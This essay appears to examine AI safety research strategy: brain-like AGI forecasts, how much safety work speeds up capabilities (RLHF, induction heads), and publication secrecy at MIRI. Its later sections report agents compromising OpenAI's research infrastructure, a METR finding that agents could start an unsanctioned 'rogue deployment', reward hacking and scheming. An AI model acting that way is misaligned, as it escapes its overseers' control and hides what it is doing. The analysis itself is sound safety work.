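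Byrnes usually illustrates the gap with learning to drive. A person learns in about a week with minimal instruction, whereas self-driving cars have taken dozens of experts, 15 years and $5 billion. One reader objected that the person also has years of everyday experience and drives on roads that engineers have spent a century adapting to human drivers. They thought rewards affect how quickly people learn but don't explain most of this difference. If that is true in general, publishing work on rewards is less dangerous than Marblestone's hunch implies. A funder can reduce the risk further by favoring projects that study whom an agent cares about over projects that study what makes it explore.

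### Which half the money supports

The Astera Institute has supported Byrnes's research since August 2022. It is now spending far more on research into the other half of the brain. In December 2025, Astera (2025) announced at least $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for her work on how the brain recognises faces and objects. Two months later, Astera's co-founder McCaleb announced more than $1 billion over the coming decade to build brain-inspired AGI (*Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, 2026). It is unclear whether the two sums overlap.

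McCaleb wants systems that learn continuously, need only a handful of examples, and can plan over long sequences of actions. These are all abilities of the learner. The team will also study how an agent can work out which of its actions earned a reward, but this is part of learning from rewards, which Byrnes thinks already gets nearly all the attention. McCaleb presents the work as a route to safer AI and says such systems could be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive", but on Byrnes's account, an AI could perceive the world just as people do and still be indifferent to them.

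Byrnes is much more enthusiastic about connectomics, the mapping of how neurons connect. He argues that a wiring map of the cortex mostly records what one animal has learned, and reveals the learning algorithm only indirectly. Neuroscientists have also already studied the cortex extensively. But the hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of peculiar circuits that most researchers trace only if a disease is involved, so cheap maps of those regions would help a lot. One reviewer of *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* agreed that the technology arguably helps alignment more than capability. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* acknowledges that connectomics could be an exception to its argument.

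This resembles Eth's search for a tool that only the safe technology needs, but connectomics fits that description less well. A map of a whole brain includes the cortex, and a map of the steering circuits would include any built-in curriculum of the kind Marblestone suspects exists.

Marblestone and Payne make the most concrete proposal in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*. They want the US Congress to spend $150 million over five years on complete maps of the brains of a male mouse, a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form monogamous bonds, tree shrews are highly territorial, and naked mole-rats live in unusually cooperative colonies. Comparing the animals' brain circuits might show which circuits produce these differences in behaviour. Marblestone and Payne hope AI developers will use the results as a template for pro-social circuits in frontier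 models.

Marblestone and Payne both lead organisations in this field, so they are not neutral judges of its value. They also promise a wiring template for energy-efficient computer chips, which would increase AI capabilities. Byrnes seriously doubts whether human social drives resemble even a chimpanzee's, so lessons from voles may not transfer. But at $30 million a year, the maps would cost less than a third of what Astera has committed to brain-inspired AI, and most of their safety value comes from the half of the brain that Astera's programmes largely do not cover.

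### Byrnes's forecast of a sudden jump

Byrnes cares so much about the order of discovery because he expects very little time between the first impressive brain-like system and superintelligence. In 2025 he guessed that getting from one to the other would take between 0 and 30 person-years of research. Thirty person-years is two years' work for 15 people, or about five weeks' work for 300 if they could divide it perfectly. He contrasted this with the language-model scenario *AI 2027*, which puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

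Byrnes starts from the cortex, which has a fairly uniform structure. The same brain design that evolved on the African savannah has since produced farming, computers and rockets. He infers that a relatively simple learning algorithm can do all this and that nobody has found it yet. He guesses that it could be trained to human level on roughly one gaming graphics card, with about a thousandth of the computing that developers were using for language models in 2022. If he is right, tens of thousands of groups could train it, and governments could not control the technology by watching large data centres.

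He compares the new paradigm to AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without copying human games. Such a system is useless for a long time. In his view, anything that might stop it from surpassing people would also stop it from doing original intellectual work, so once it can do such work, few obstacles to surpassing people remain.

Byrnes also thinks a brain-like agent would be harder to control than a language model. He argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating text, which also gives them human habits, such as taking an instruction in its ordinary sense. A brain-like agent would get its ability from pursuing rewards, so it would lack those habits. It would also keep learning after its developers had tested it.

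Byrnes's forecast now looks wrong about language models, which he expected to level off before they could work out much beyond existing human knowledge. AI has since solved open problems in mathematics that people had failed to solve for decades. But a much more efficient learning algorithm may exist even if language models never level off, and AI systems that are good at research might find it sooner than people would.

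### What mixing in imitation could change

Greenblatt, who doubted that safer paradigms could be made competitive, also doubted that a brain-like one would arrive so abruptly. Somebody will have a worse version of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one, and developers will probably combine that version with language models or train it partly by imitation because they want results early. The worse version will also need far more computing power. Greenblatt expected a system trained on a very large cluster to automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming graphics card.

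The two of them drew different lessons from Go. AlphaGo Zero, which also learned by playing itself, went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to somewhat better than the best between hours 15 and 40 of one training run, while its total computing less than tripled. Greenblatt thought this looked misleadingly fast and estimated that, with the best use of computing at each level, going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one would take 30 to 300 times the computing.

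For AI in general, Greenblatt expected slower gains around the level of top humans, about 1.2 standard deviations (a measure of the spread among people) for each tenfold increase in computing. The improvement in Go was about 5.5 standard deviations. At the slower rate, it would take roughly 38,000 times as much computing (10<sup>5.5/1.2</sup>).

If a laboratory's first human-level system filled a large data centre, the laboratory could not get 38,000 times more computing power for years. But if Byrnes is right that one gaming card is enough for a human-level system, a company with 100,000 such chips already has more than 38,000 times what it needs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how inefficient the early versions will be. Greenblatt suggested that they might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime to match top experts.

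Byrnes and Greenblatt also disagreed about whether imitation would help. Byrnes gave the example of Alice, who hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means, whereas a pure imitator would learn to repeat it. He expected that an imitation module would make Alice a worse learner, and that any system that used imitation would do no better than a language model. Greenblatt replied that developers could use human data less crudely. Language models trained on miscellaneous computer code get better at many unrelated tasks, and people also learn from one another, but from much less data.

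Another commenter argued that because evolution works by small steps, the brain's algorithm must consist of many individually useful innovations, so partial copies should be useful too. The reply was that engineers also developed the steam engine gradually, yet someone copying a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. Both points are fair, but neither establishes which pieces of the cortex would work alone.

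Developers have borrowed pieces of brain-like learning before. DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games used a version of the brain's rehearsal of past experience, along with a learning rule that resembles the behaviour of dopamine neurons. Both help an agent learn without affecting what it cares about. Byrnes thinks that the remaining pieces, apart from the cortex's own algorithm, are either useless to language models or already familiar to the people who build them. *My research agenda and work* holds instead that the most likely route to an AI capable of taking control is a language model with added systems for continuous learning and for managing its own goals and plans, though it still treats Byrnes's scenario as possible.

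Abandoning language models altogether would be the best outcome if developers replaced them with world models or honest predictors, but it may be the most dangerous if they replaced them with brain-like learning. A hybrid of brain-like learning and a language model could retain some of the human habits that come from imitation. If it needed a huge cluster, few organisations could build it, and governments could locate them. Its early failures would also give people some warning, whereas Byrnes's scenario allows for almost none.

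These advantages could disappear. Byrnes expects language models to scheme too if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning, so adding reward-driven continuous learning to a language model may gradually remove whatever safety imitation provided. A successful hybrid would also show other developers that the new algorithm works, and they could then try it without the language model. And if Greenblatt is right that partial versions are useful, research on brain-like learning will strengthen language models for years before it produces a separate paradigm, whether or not it makes them safer.

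### How much alignment research would carry over

Most alignment researchers study language models. One of them, writing for a programme at Redwood Research, concluded that a surprising amount of this work would still be useful if the first AI able to take over were not a language model. Researchers could use the same tests on a new system if those tests measure only outward behaviour. They could also repeat experiments in which they deliberately train a system to have a hidden aim and then see whether auditors can find it.

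Some methods for reading a network's internal activity might work too. A general system needs only a little of its knowledge for any one task, so researchers could look for the few components active during that task and interpret those. If different AI systems form similar concepts, a language model might help translate the new system's activity into English. But methods that depend on reading a model's written reasoning would be useless on a system that doesn't write any.

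A test that runs on a new system may still measure the wrong thing. A questionnaire that reliably detects flattery in language models could have no predictive value for an agent that learned everything from rewards.

The Redwood writer also assumed that the new systems would be at least as powerful as current language models but not wildly superhuman. If Byrnes's forecast is right, that might be true for only a few weeks, hardly enough time to rerun years of experiments. A hybrid that made the transition gradual would give researchers time to find out which of their methods still work and repair the others.

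Continuous learning causes trouble in both cases. Byrnes points out that a brain-like system could have millions of learned concepts that keep changing, and that a company that pauses to inspect them may lose to one that doesn't. Language models could probably do much of the inspection, which would make the number of concepts less of a problem, but they would have to continue for as long as the system kept learning.

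Trustworthy language models could also monitor the new system and help train it, while badly misaligned ones might sabotage its training. This is perhaps the best reason to work on language models even if one expects a brain-like successor. Byrnes welcomes their help, but in 2025 he expected them to remain ordinary tools, like a search engine or a programming environment. Language models now do a growing share of research, so he seems to have underestimated them. He was more pessimistic about help from brain-like systems, because he thinks that once they can do alignment research, they will find it much easier to invent superintelligence.

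Researchers could check part of this now, without a brain-like system. They could take a behavioural test that predicts dishonesty in language models, adapt it for small agents trained from scratch with reinforcement learning, and see whether it still predicts how the agents behave when unsupervised.

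## How much sooner a capability arrives because of safety-motivated work

An assessor can break counterfactual acceleration into parts and estimate each one. Nobody can observe it directly, because it depends on what would have happened without the safety researchers' work.

### The three parts of an estimate

- *T* is the lead, meaning how much earlier the result appears than it would have if the safety researchers had done something else.
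- *u* is the chance that developers notice the result and use it before they would have found it themselves.
- *f* is the pass-through, meaning how many months earlier dangerous capability arrives for each month of lead. It is 0 if something else is holding up progress, and 1 if this result is the only thing missing.

The expected acceleration is *u* × *f* × *T*.

Suppose a safety group publishes a rule that lets agents learn from fewer examples. Its advisers think somebody else would have published the rule 6 months later (30% likely), 18 months later (50%) or 48 months later (20%). The average lead is then 0.3 × 6 + 0.5 × 18 + 0.2 × 48 = 20.4 months. They put *u*, the chance that the rule gets used, at 40%, because most published ideas are never used. They put *f*, the fraction of the lead by which the capability itself arrives sooner, at 0.1, because developers also need chips, data and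 many other ideas. The expected acceleration is 0.4 × 0.1 × 20.4 months, or about 25 days. Nearly half of that comes from the 20% chance of a 48-month lead, so that unlikely case deserves careful thought.

In this example, the rule is one more improvement to language models. If it were the last missing piece of a brain-like learner, *f* could be close to 1, and the same lead would bring dangerous capability forward by about eight months. A project that might open a second frontier can therefore bring dangerous capability forward by much more than one that only improves the first, even if both are equally original.

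A short lead limits the benefits of safety-motivated work as well as the harm. A group that excuses its work because others were about to publish the same thing also has to accept that being first did little good, unless it used the head start for something.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The most argued-over case began as a safety project. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, first wrote about the idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, goes like this:

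1. An AI system makes two attempts at a task, such as getting a simulated robot to do a backflip.
2. A person picks the better attempt.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns to give scores that predict such choices. If two scores differ by *d*, the predicted chance that the person prefers the higher-scoring attempt is 1/(1 + e<sup>−*d*</sup>), so a difference of 1 means 73%.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the system to make attempts that the reward model scores highly.

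According to Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a language-model prototype in mid-2017 did not look good enough to scale up. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving built a larger team, which finished its first language-model project in 2019, and later work made RLHF ready for products. OpenAI used it in 2022 for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions, and then for ChatGPT, which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in two months.

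Christiano expected simple reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to fail eventually, because people can't always judge whether an AI system's actions are good. He wanted to get it working so that researchers could study its failures and try to fix them. He thought RLHF had made little commercial difference, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well and other people would have developed RLHF by the time it mattered. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days (0.3% of four years is about four days).

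Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the essay appeared, thought this was far too low. He estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano replied that ChatGPT went viral because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

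Habryka and Christiano made progress once they converted money into time. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so another $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano thought that might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and estimated that the whole ChatGPT release brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate for the release was 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go much more directly into AGI than most AI spending, and saw some chance that the release had made a huge difference to the race between companies. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which implies that RLHF brought AGI forward by at least four to eight weeks, roughly ten times Christiano's estimate of a few days.

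Christiano saw only modest differences between a version of OpenAI's model trained to imitate the answers that reviewers rated highest and the next version, trained with full RLHF. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two versions. Habryka pointed to the Bing chatbot, which Microsoft had reportedly trained without RLHF. It behaved so badly in early 2023 that he considered it unsellable. Another participant thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not.

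Habryka's best point, about the lead, was that the only capabilities laboratory besides OpenAI to set up its own RLHF work before ChatGPT was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. He overlooked DeepMind, which used RLHF on its chatbot Sparrow in 2022, but that work was hardly independent because Irving had moved there from OpenAI. If the method had been as inevitable as Christiano thought, someone unconnected with OpenAI should have been further along. Christiano's best point, about the pass-through, was that a popular product affects dangerous capability only indirectly, through investment.

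Another critic, in the discussion of Christiano's essay, argued that his work on RLHF was neutral if other people would have developed it anyway, and harmful if they would not have. Christiano answered that most research mainly makes things happen sooner, and that people have to weigh a harm against the benefits before they call the work harmful overall. He is right, but whether the work was harmful overall then depends on how safety researchers used the head start. Christiano conceded that most of the follow-up methods had not worked well on GPT-3. He had expected some of them to become interesting on models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. Safety researchers could have worked on something else while they waited for larger models.

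As of 2026, developers train their leading models on rewards from software tests, proof checkers and other AI models as well as from people. Researchers still haven't solved the safety problem that Christiano wanted to reach, which is how to train a system whose work people can't judge.

### Induction heads and faster architectures

The second case comes from interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described *induction heads*, parts of a transformer that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy whatever followed it. If a document has mentioned "Priya Raman", an induction head helps the model follow the next "Priya" with "Raman". The team argued that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to pick up patterns from its prompt.

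Later that year, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used the finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* to improve the state space model, a rival to the transformer. Transformers compare every word with every other word, an operation called attention, so the computation they need grows with the square of the text's length. State space models carry a running summary forward instead, and their computation grows almost in proportion to length, but they were worse at language. To find out why, the team gave small models two tests. In one, the model had to recall the symbol that followed a special marker. In the other, called associative recall, it read pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and had to supply the number that went with "a".

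The older designs could not reliably recall what came after a particular event or compare symbols far apart in the text. The new layer, H3, stores recent symbols in a list, keeps selected ones for the rest of the text, and uses multiplication to compare them with the current symbol.

| | Transformer | H3 | S4D (older) | Gated State Spaces (older) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker test, % correct (chance is 5) | 100 | 100 | 35.6 | 6.8 |
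| Associative recall, % correct (chance is 25) | 100 | 99.8 | 86 | 78 |
| Perplexity on web text | 20.6 | 21.0 | 24.9 | 24.0 |
| Perplexity with two attention layers added | – | 19.6 | – | 19.8 |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better. The spillover looks large in the third row, where a design guided by interpretability closed most of the gap with transformers. It looks small in the last row, because once the builders added two ordinary attention layers, one of the older designs did almost as well as H3, and both beat the transformer. Researchers had also used associative recall as a test for years before anyone described induction heads. And Fu and colleagues got much of H3's speed from a new algorithm for running such models on modern chips, which had nothing to do with interpretability.

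In 2023, several of the same researchers and Yoshua Bengio used similar tests to help develop Hyena. Neither H3 nor Hyena displaced the transformer. Tri Dao, one of H3's two lead developers, later co-invented Mamba, a better-known state space model. In a 2025 discussion, one participant listed Mamba among four designs that match transformers without clearly beating them. The tests have lasted longer than the architectures. *Zoology* (2023) measured recall in efficient language models, and *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) is a new benchmark for studying how transformers do induction.

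Developers certainly noticed and used this finding, so *u* was high, but *f* seems to have been tiny. The work on induction heads very likely brought dangerous capability forward by a few days at most.

### Whether someone would already have found a better paradigm

A very large acceleration needs a much better idea than H3. One common argument is that if such an idea existed, somebody would already have found it, because a far more powerful way of building AI would be worth an enormous amount of money and thousands of capable people are looking for one.

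Byrnes, who expects a brain-like paradigm to overtake language models, concedes that long-overlooked breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could be extremely profitable. But he lists a few inventions that could have come years earlier: wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. His main evidence is the human brain, which he thinks runs a much better learning algorithm than any people have written down.

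Others in the discussion disagreed about how much the failure to find one proves. One noted that a training run using roughly as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. Few people have been able to try many unusual ideas at that scale, so their lack of success is weaker evidence than it looks. Another replied that neuroscience is an old field that still hasn't found the brain's algorithm, and saw no compelling reason to expect it to do so within ten years. A third inferred from the roughly equal performance of Mamba, transformers and other designs that they all face the same limit and that most gains come from scale. But the limit might come from the general approach these designs share, in which case a different approach could avoid it.

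The argument is good evidence against easy improvements to the present recipe, because many people are testing them. It is much weaker evidence against ideas that require an unfashionable starting point, as most safer paradigms do.

To explain why companies have not already adopted an alternative paradigm, its supporters have to say that the companies overlooked it, as Bengio does about Scientist AI. But an overlooked idea is the kind that has a long lead. A group can't comfortably tell funders both that the industry would have missed its idea for ten years and that publishing it will speed nobody up. The group can still argue that *u* or *f* is low, for instance because the idea adds little besides honesty, but it can't assume this.

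### A few safety researchers among many

Christiano generally expects safety-motivated work to speed up capabilities only slightly, because safety researchers are a small fraction of the field, most of them aren't trying to speed anything up, and each extra person adds less when so many are already at work. Byrnes estimates that perhaps 1,000 times as much money and effort goes into making reinforcement-learning agents more powerful as into making them safe.

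In a crowded area the reasoning is sound. Suppose 10,000 people are working towards a result that needs 50,000 person-years, so they reach it in five years. If ten of them are safety researchers and they all leave, the result arrives about two days later. Now take a neglected area with 20 people, ten of them safety researchers, and a result that needs 100 person-years. It also arrives in five years, but if the ten leave, it takes ten. The same ten people cause an acceleration of two days in one case and five years in the other. (Both figures assume that effort simply adds up, which it doesn't quite.)

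Safety researchers who work on alternative paradigms have usually chosen areas with few other researchers, so their share of the whole field is a poor measure of how much they speed up a capability. Once they publish a useful result, thousands of capabilities researchers can start building on it, which can make the capability arrive even sooner.

In a deeper disagreement with Habryka about this, Christiano complained that people who worry about acceleration blame so many separate events for the pace of AI that the claimed effects add up to far more than the total. Another participant answered that counterfactual effects can do that. If two founders start a company that neither would have started alone, each is responsible for its full value, so their contributions sum to twice that value. The arithmetic is fair, but an assessor who uses it to justify a large estimate should be able to name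 the step that nobody else would have taken.

### Speeding up language-model agents

In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Christiano argued that speeding up language-model agents was roughly neutral for safety and perhaps good. These agents are programs that call a language model repeatedly to plan, use tools and react to the results.

One reason was that the agents of 2023 worked through steps that a person could read and would probably approve of. Better agents would also let people get the same usefulness from weaker underlying models, which he thought were less likely to be hiding anything.

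Christiano's other reason was that delaying work on agents sets up a sudden jump in capability later. Companies were spending billions on larger models and comparatively little on agents. He called this "dry tinder", because a modest investment later could improve AI very quickly. He guessed that if better agents sped AI up by one day now, progress would be half a day slower later, because the easy improvements would already have been made, though he was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 of a day. Later days are worth more, because researchers will have dangerous systems to study and governments respond to what AI can already do. If a later day is worth two early days, losing one day now and regaining half a day later breaks even (0.5 × 2 = 1). If a later day is worth three early days, the result is a net gain of half an early day. If only 0.2 of a day is regained and later days are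 worth double, the result is a net loss of 0.6 of an early day.

Christiano offered the argument as a reason to worry less about safety work that speeds up agents as a side effect. He did not want safety researchers to speed them up deliberately, since companies would do that anyway.

Later events have counted against Christiano's claim about design. He suggested that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared, because nobody had to train them on measurable goals. Companies then trained them on such goals anyway, using reinforcement learning on whole tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. METR, an organisation that evaluates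 AI systems, investigated the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing.

In fairness to Christiano, he was praising agents made of readable steps, which are not quite the agents that companies later built. But anyone who argues for speeding up a technology because its current design is safe has to consider what developers will turn it into, and that applies to every alternative paradigm too.

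His view that later days are worth more has held up better, because the failures were visible and OpenAI reacted to them. Its safety and alignment work, counted in workweeks, rose 77% between January and September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI linked the rise partly to the July incident.

The same events show that a restriction may save little time. In August OpenAI put extra security limits on its Astra model, and the computing it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Researchers shifted to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. Similarly, developers who are denied one idea will presumably work on the next best one.

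### When AI systems do much of the research

Christiano's half-day estimate assumes that early progress uses up easy improvements. By autumn 2026 agents were also helping to find new ones. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week METR study of Anthropic, which found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

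If agents speed up the work that produces better agents, a day gained early may bring later capabilities closer by more than a day, with no slowdown afterward to offset the gain. Christiano acknowledged that his number could be negative.

OpenAI's figures support the same conclusion. In mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. By October agents working without human help finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents.

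AI assistance shortens *T*, the time until other people would rediscover a result, by an amount that depends on what the discovery requires. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that for overall progress to double, researchers' labour must much more than double. Part of the progress comes from extra computing power, which AI assistance has not sped up, so software has to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, or four to nine times. Cotra's rough figure for today is ten times, because easy ideas also run out faster, and Anthropic's staff informally say twelve. Kwa (2026) gives a more cautious figure of more than two, based on an eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's staff merge each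 day, and colleagues at METR dispute even that.

Suppose somebody would have rediscovered an idea in 24 months at the old pace. If the idea needs large experiments, doubling the pace cuts that to 12 months. If it needs mostly thought and small tests, a tenfold boost to labour cuts it to less than three. Mathematical theories of agents fall into the second category, and so does brain-like learning if Byrnes is right about how little computing it needs.

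These figures apply only if someone assigns the agents to the problem. OpenAI reports that high-level planning is still a minimal fraction of what its agents write, and that people set the research priorities. Byrnes likewise expects language models to help a human discover the next paradigm rather than discover it themselves. An unfashionable research direction could stay neglected for some time while other research speeds up.

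Second, developers can do more with what they read. A promising sketch often goes unused because a skilled team would need months to work out the details, and agents can now do much of that work. In the learning rule example, suppose faster research halves the average lead to 10.2 months but doubles the chance of use to 80%. The expected acceleration is still 25 days, but if the time left before dangerous capability has also halved, 25 days is twice as large a share of that time. If agents can also supply parts of the idea that the safety group never worked out, *f* might rise from 0.1 to 0.2, which would make the acceleration 50 days.

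Safety researchers can also use agents to finish their own half-built ideas. Byrnes doubts that this will restore the balance, because people could already have done far more safety work and mostly chose other work. OpenAI's 77% rise is slight evidence that priorities can change, at least after a bad scare.

Publishing an incomplete idea used to be fairly safe, because hardly anyone would spend a year completing somebody else's. Now, if the idea comes with a test of success that is easy to run, a laboratory can have agents working on it the same day and keep them running until an attempt passes.

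## What to publish, when and to whom

A safety group with a new result can publish all of it, publish only the part that serves safety, delay, share it with selected people, or keep it private. Caution has an advantage, because a group can publish later but can't undo publication. Its drawbacks are easy to overlook, though, because they are mostly missed chances for the result to help people.

### What each choice gains and costs

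Publishing everything brings the most help from other researchers. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, writing about interpretability research, argue that alignment is probably too hard to solve if researchers can't see one another's work. Newcomers can build only on what they can read, and researchers check and explain their results more carefully when strangers will see them. AMI Labs has promised to work openly on world models, and ARIA has promised the same for its proof tools. The drawback is that most readers of a machine-learning paper want to make AI more powerful, and they get the useful parts as soon as everyone else does.

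A group that publishes only the safety part keeps much of this help, if that part makes sense alone. Kosoy similarly publishes the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism but doesn't discuss rough implementations in public. The other participant in the 2025 discussion accepted this, but pointed out that they could then go no further in discussing whether the theory could compete with language models. Outsiders can't judge whether an alternative is viable if the evidence is in the unpublished part.

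Delaying publication is useful if the group will use the time, for example to finish a safeguard or find out where an idea leads. But during the delay, other safety researchers can't build on the result, and one of them may waste a year rediscovering it.

A group can also start with a small audience, as Hobbhahn and Chan recommend for work that might add a lot of capability. They describe a sequence that starts with a private document for a few trusted people, followed by a post on a forum such as LessWrong, a public preprint, and then a conference paper. The private document usually leaves out newcomers. Each later step reaches more people, but a smaller share of them care about safety. A post that goes viral can quickly reach the wider audiences of later steps.

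Closed research protects an idea only until someone leaks it or finds it independently, and the researchers lose nearly all outside criticism. One organisation kept its research closed for several years while looking for a replacement for the basic method of modern AI.

### MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, began the work in 2017. Developers train nearly all neural networks by gradient descent. A program measures the network's error, adjusts each of the network's numbers slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. The method works on a huge range of problems, but the resulting networks are hard to interpret.

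In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described the search for "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization". He wanted methods that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but be transparent from the start. They didn't have to be as fast or convenient, and he warned that they would not be classifying images of cats any time soon.

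MIRI's first goal was "deconfusion", by which Soares meant making it possible for people to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. In 1700, for example, even the best mathematicians were confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, but a student today can learn the answer. Soares compared MIRI's work to the laboratory notes of Michael Faraday, who understood a great deal about electromagnetism but needed hundreds of pages to convey what James Clerk Maxwell later put into a few equations. Soares thought hardly anyone would benefit from reading MIRI's notes until somebody had condensed them in the same way.

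MIRI therefore chose to keep most of its results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually for a particular safety benefit. *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (Axios, 2018) called this the most extreme reaction Axios had yet seen to worries about open research.

Besides avoiding danger, MIRI wanted to spend less time explaining itself. Its researchers had also noticed that they avoided ideas whose effect on capabilities they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats, because they could have the idea first and worry later about whether to publish it.

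### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used interval arithmetic to explain which insights MIRI should spread. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds its answers without reporting how large the error has become. Interval arithmetic instead keeps a lower and an upper bound on the true answer. If a number lies between 2 and 2.1, for example, its square root lies between 1.414 and 1.450. Tracking the bounds makes calculation more reliable but no faster, because the computer has to do more work. Soares wanted MIRI to distribute insights like this as widely as possible, so that capabilities researchers would adopt them.

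Probability theory was central to how researchers discovered machine learning, and they still think in its terms, even though the theory alone can't recognise a cat in a photograph and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability. An insight of this sort may open routes to capability that nobody can foresee when the insight first appears. Soares recommended delaying publication of such insights, possibly for a very long time.

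The test is much easier to apply in hindsight. Soares himself thought it very difficult to predict what a given insight would unlock five or ten years later. The test can mislead, for example, when applied to proof checkers. Like interval arithmetic, they make software more reliable and more laborious to write, but developers also use them to train stronger models. Training AI by trial and error requires a reliable way to tell success from failure, so an insight that adds reliability can also speed up capability gains.

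Soares added that the danger is smaller if deep learning is already on the brink of general AI. Capabilities researchers would then have little time to build anything new from MIRI's theory, and the theory would matter mainly where people could apply it directly to existing systems. He wouldn't rely on this, because people at MIRI disagreed about how much time was left and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if there was little. His point is stronger in 2026, when deep learning is far closer to general AI than it was in 2018. But now that agents can develop other people's half-finished ideas, a theory also needs less time to become dangerous.

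### What happened to the project

MIRI listed what it expected to lose through the policy:

- It would have more trouble attracting new researchers and finding out which of them it worked well with.
- Researchers elsewhere would not get its insights in time to use them.
- It would get less feedback from visitors and outside scientists.
- Donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved money.
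- Keeping secrets would have social and logistical costs of its own.

Soares hoped to make up for some of the recruiting loss and wasn't very worried about the loss to outsiders. He expected MIRI to bear the other drawbacks in full, but still thought the policy would speed up its research on balance.

In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's judgement that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. They had lost hope partly because the work was going too slowly for the time they thought was left.

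One project with nothing to compare it to isn't enough evidence to tell whether secrecy was to blame. Attempts to replace the foundations of a field usually fail whether or not anyone publishes. MIRI had expected secrecy to speed up the work, but any speedup was not enough. Money doesn't seem to have been the problem, since MIRI received about $6.4 million in 2020 even though donors could see little of the research.

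The secrecy caused a more definite loss later, because anyone who now wants to build a safer alternative to gradient descent can't find out which of Soares's three explanations is right, and may repeat MIRI's mistakes. No one can tell whether the secrecy prevented any harm either, because ideas that didn't work may have contained nothing worth stealing.

A smaller closed project at MIRI offers better evidence about secrecy itself. *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023) describes Kwa's year on a small team trying to understand idealised goal-directed thinking. Soares advised the team about one week in six. He withheld most of his detailed ideas because he considered them close to capability insights, and the team understood that it needed his approval to share the rest outside the group. Because the project's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking,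 the team would have had to work out which of its own ideas came from his before telling an outsider anything. Its members therefore had a strong reason to share nothing.

When the team finally talked to an outside researcher, he pointed out so many problems that Kwa would have left the project sooner if Kwa had known about them. Kwa concluded that the team had been too secretive, and suggested instead working openly until the results begin to look impressive and then going private. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience and poor communication with Soares.

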